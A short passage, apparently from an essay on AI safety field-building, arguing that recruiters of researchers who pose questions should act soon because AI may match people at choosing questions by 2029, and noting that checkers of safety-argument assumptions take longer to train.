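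Recruiters who want help posing questions should act soon. Murfet took more than a year to get from his first doubts to full-time work, and Winer had been at ARC for about two years when he gave his lecture. If AI becomes good at choosing questions by 2029, someone who starts in early 2027 may have a year of useful work while people still have the advantage, and someone who starts in 2028 may have none. A semester or a one-year grant suits this timeline better than a five-year programme of theorems. People who can check a safety argument's assumptions should be needed for longer, but they also take time to train because they have to learn enough about AI systems to recognise an assumption that no real system meets.
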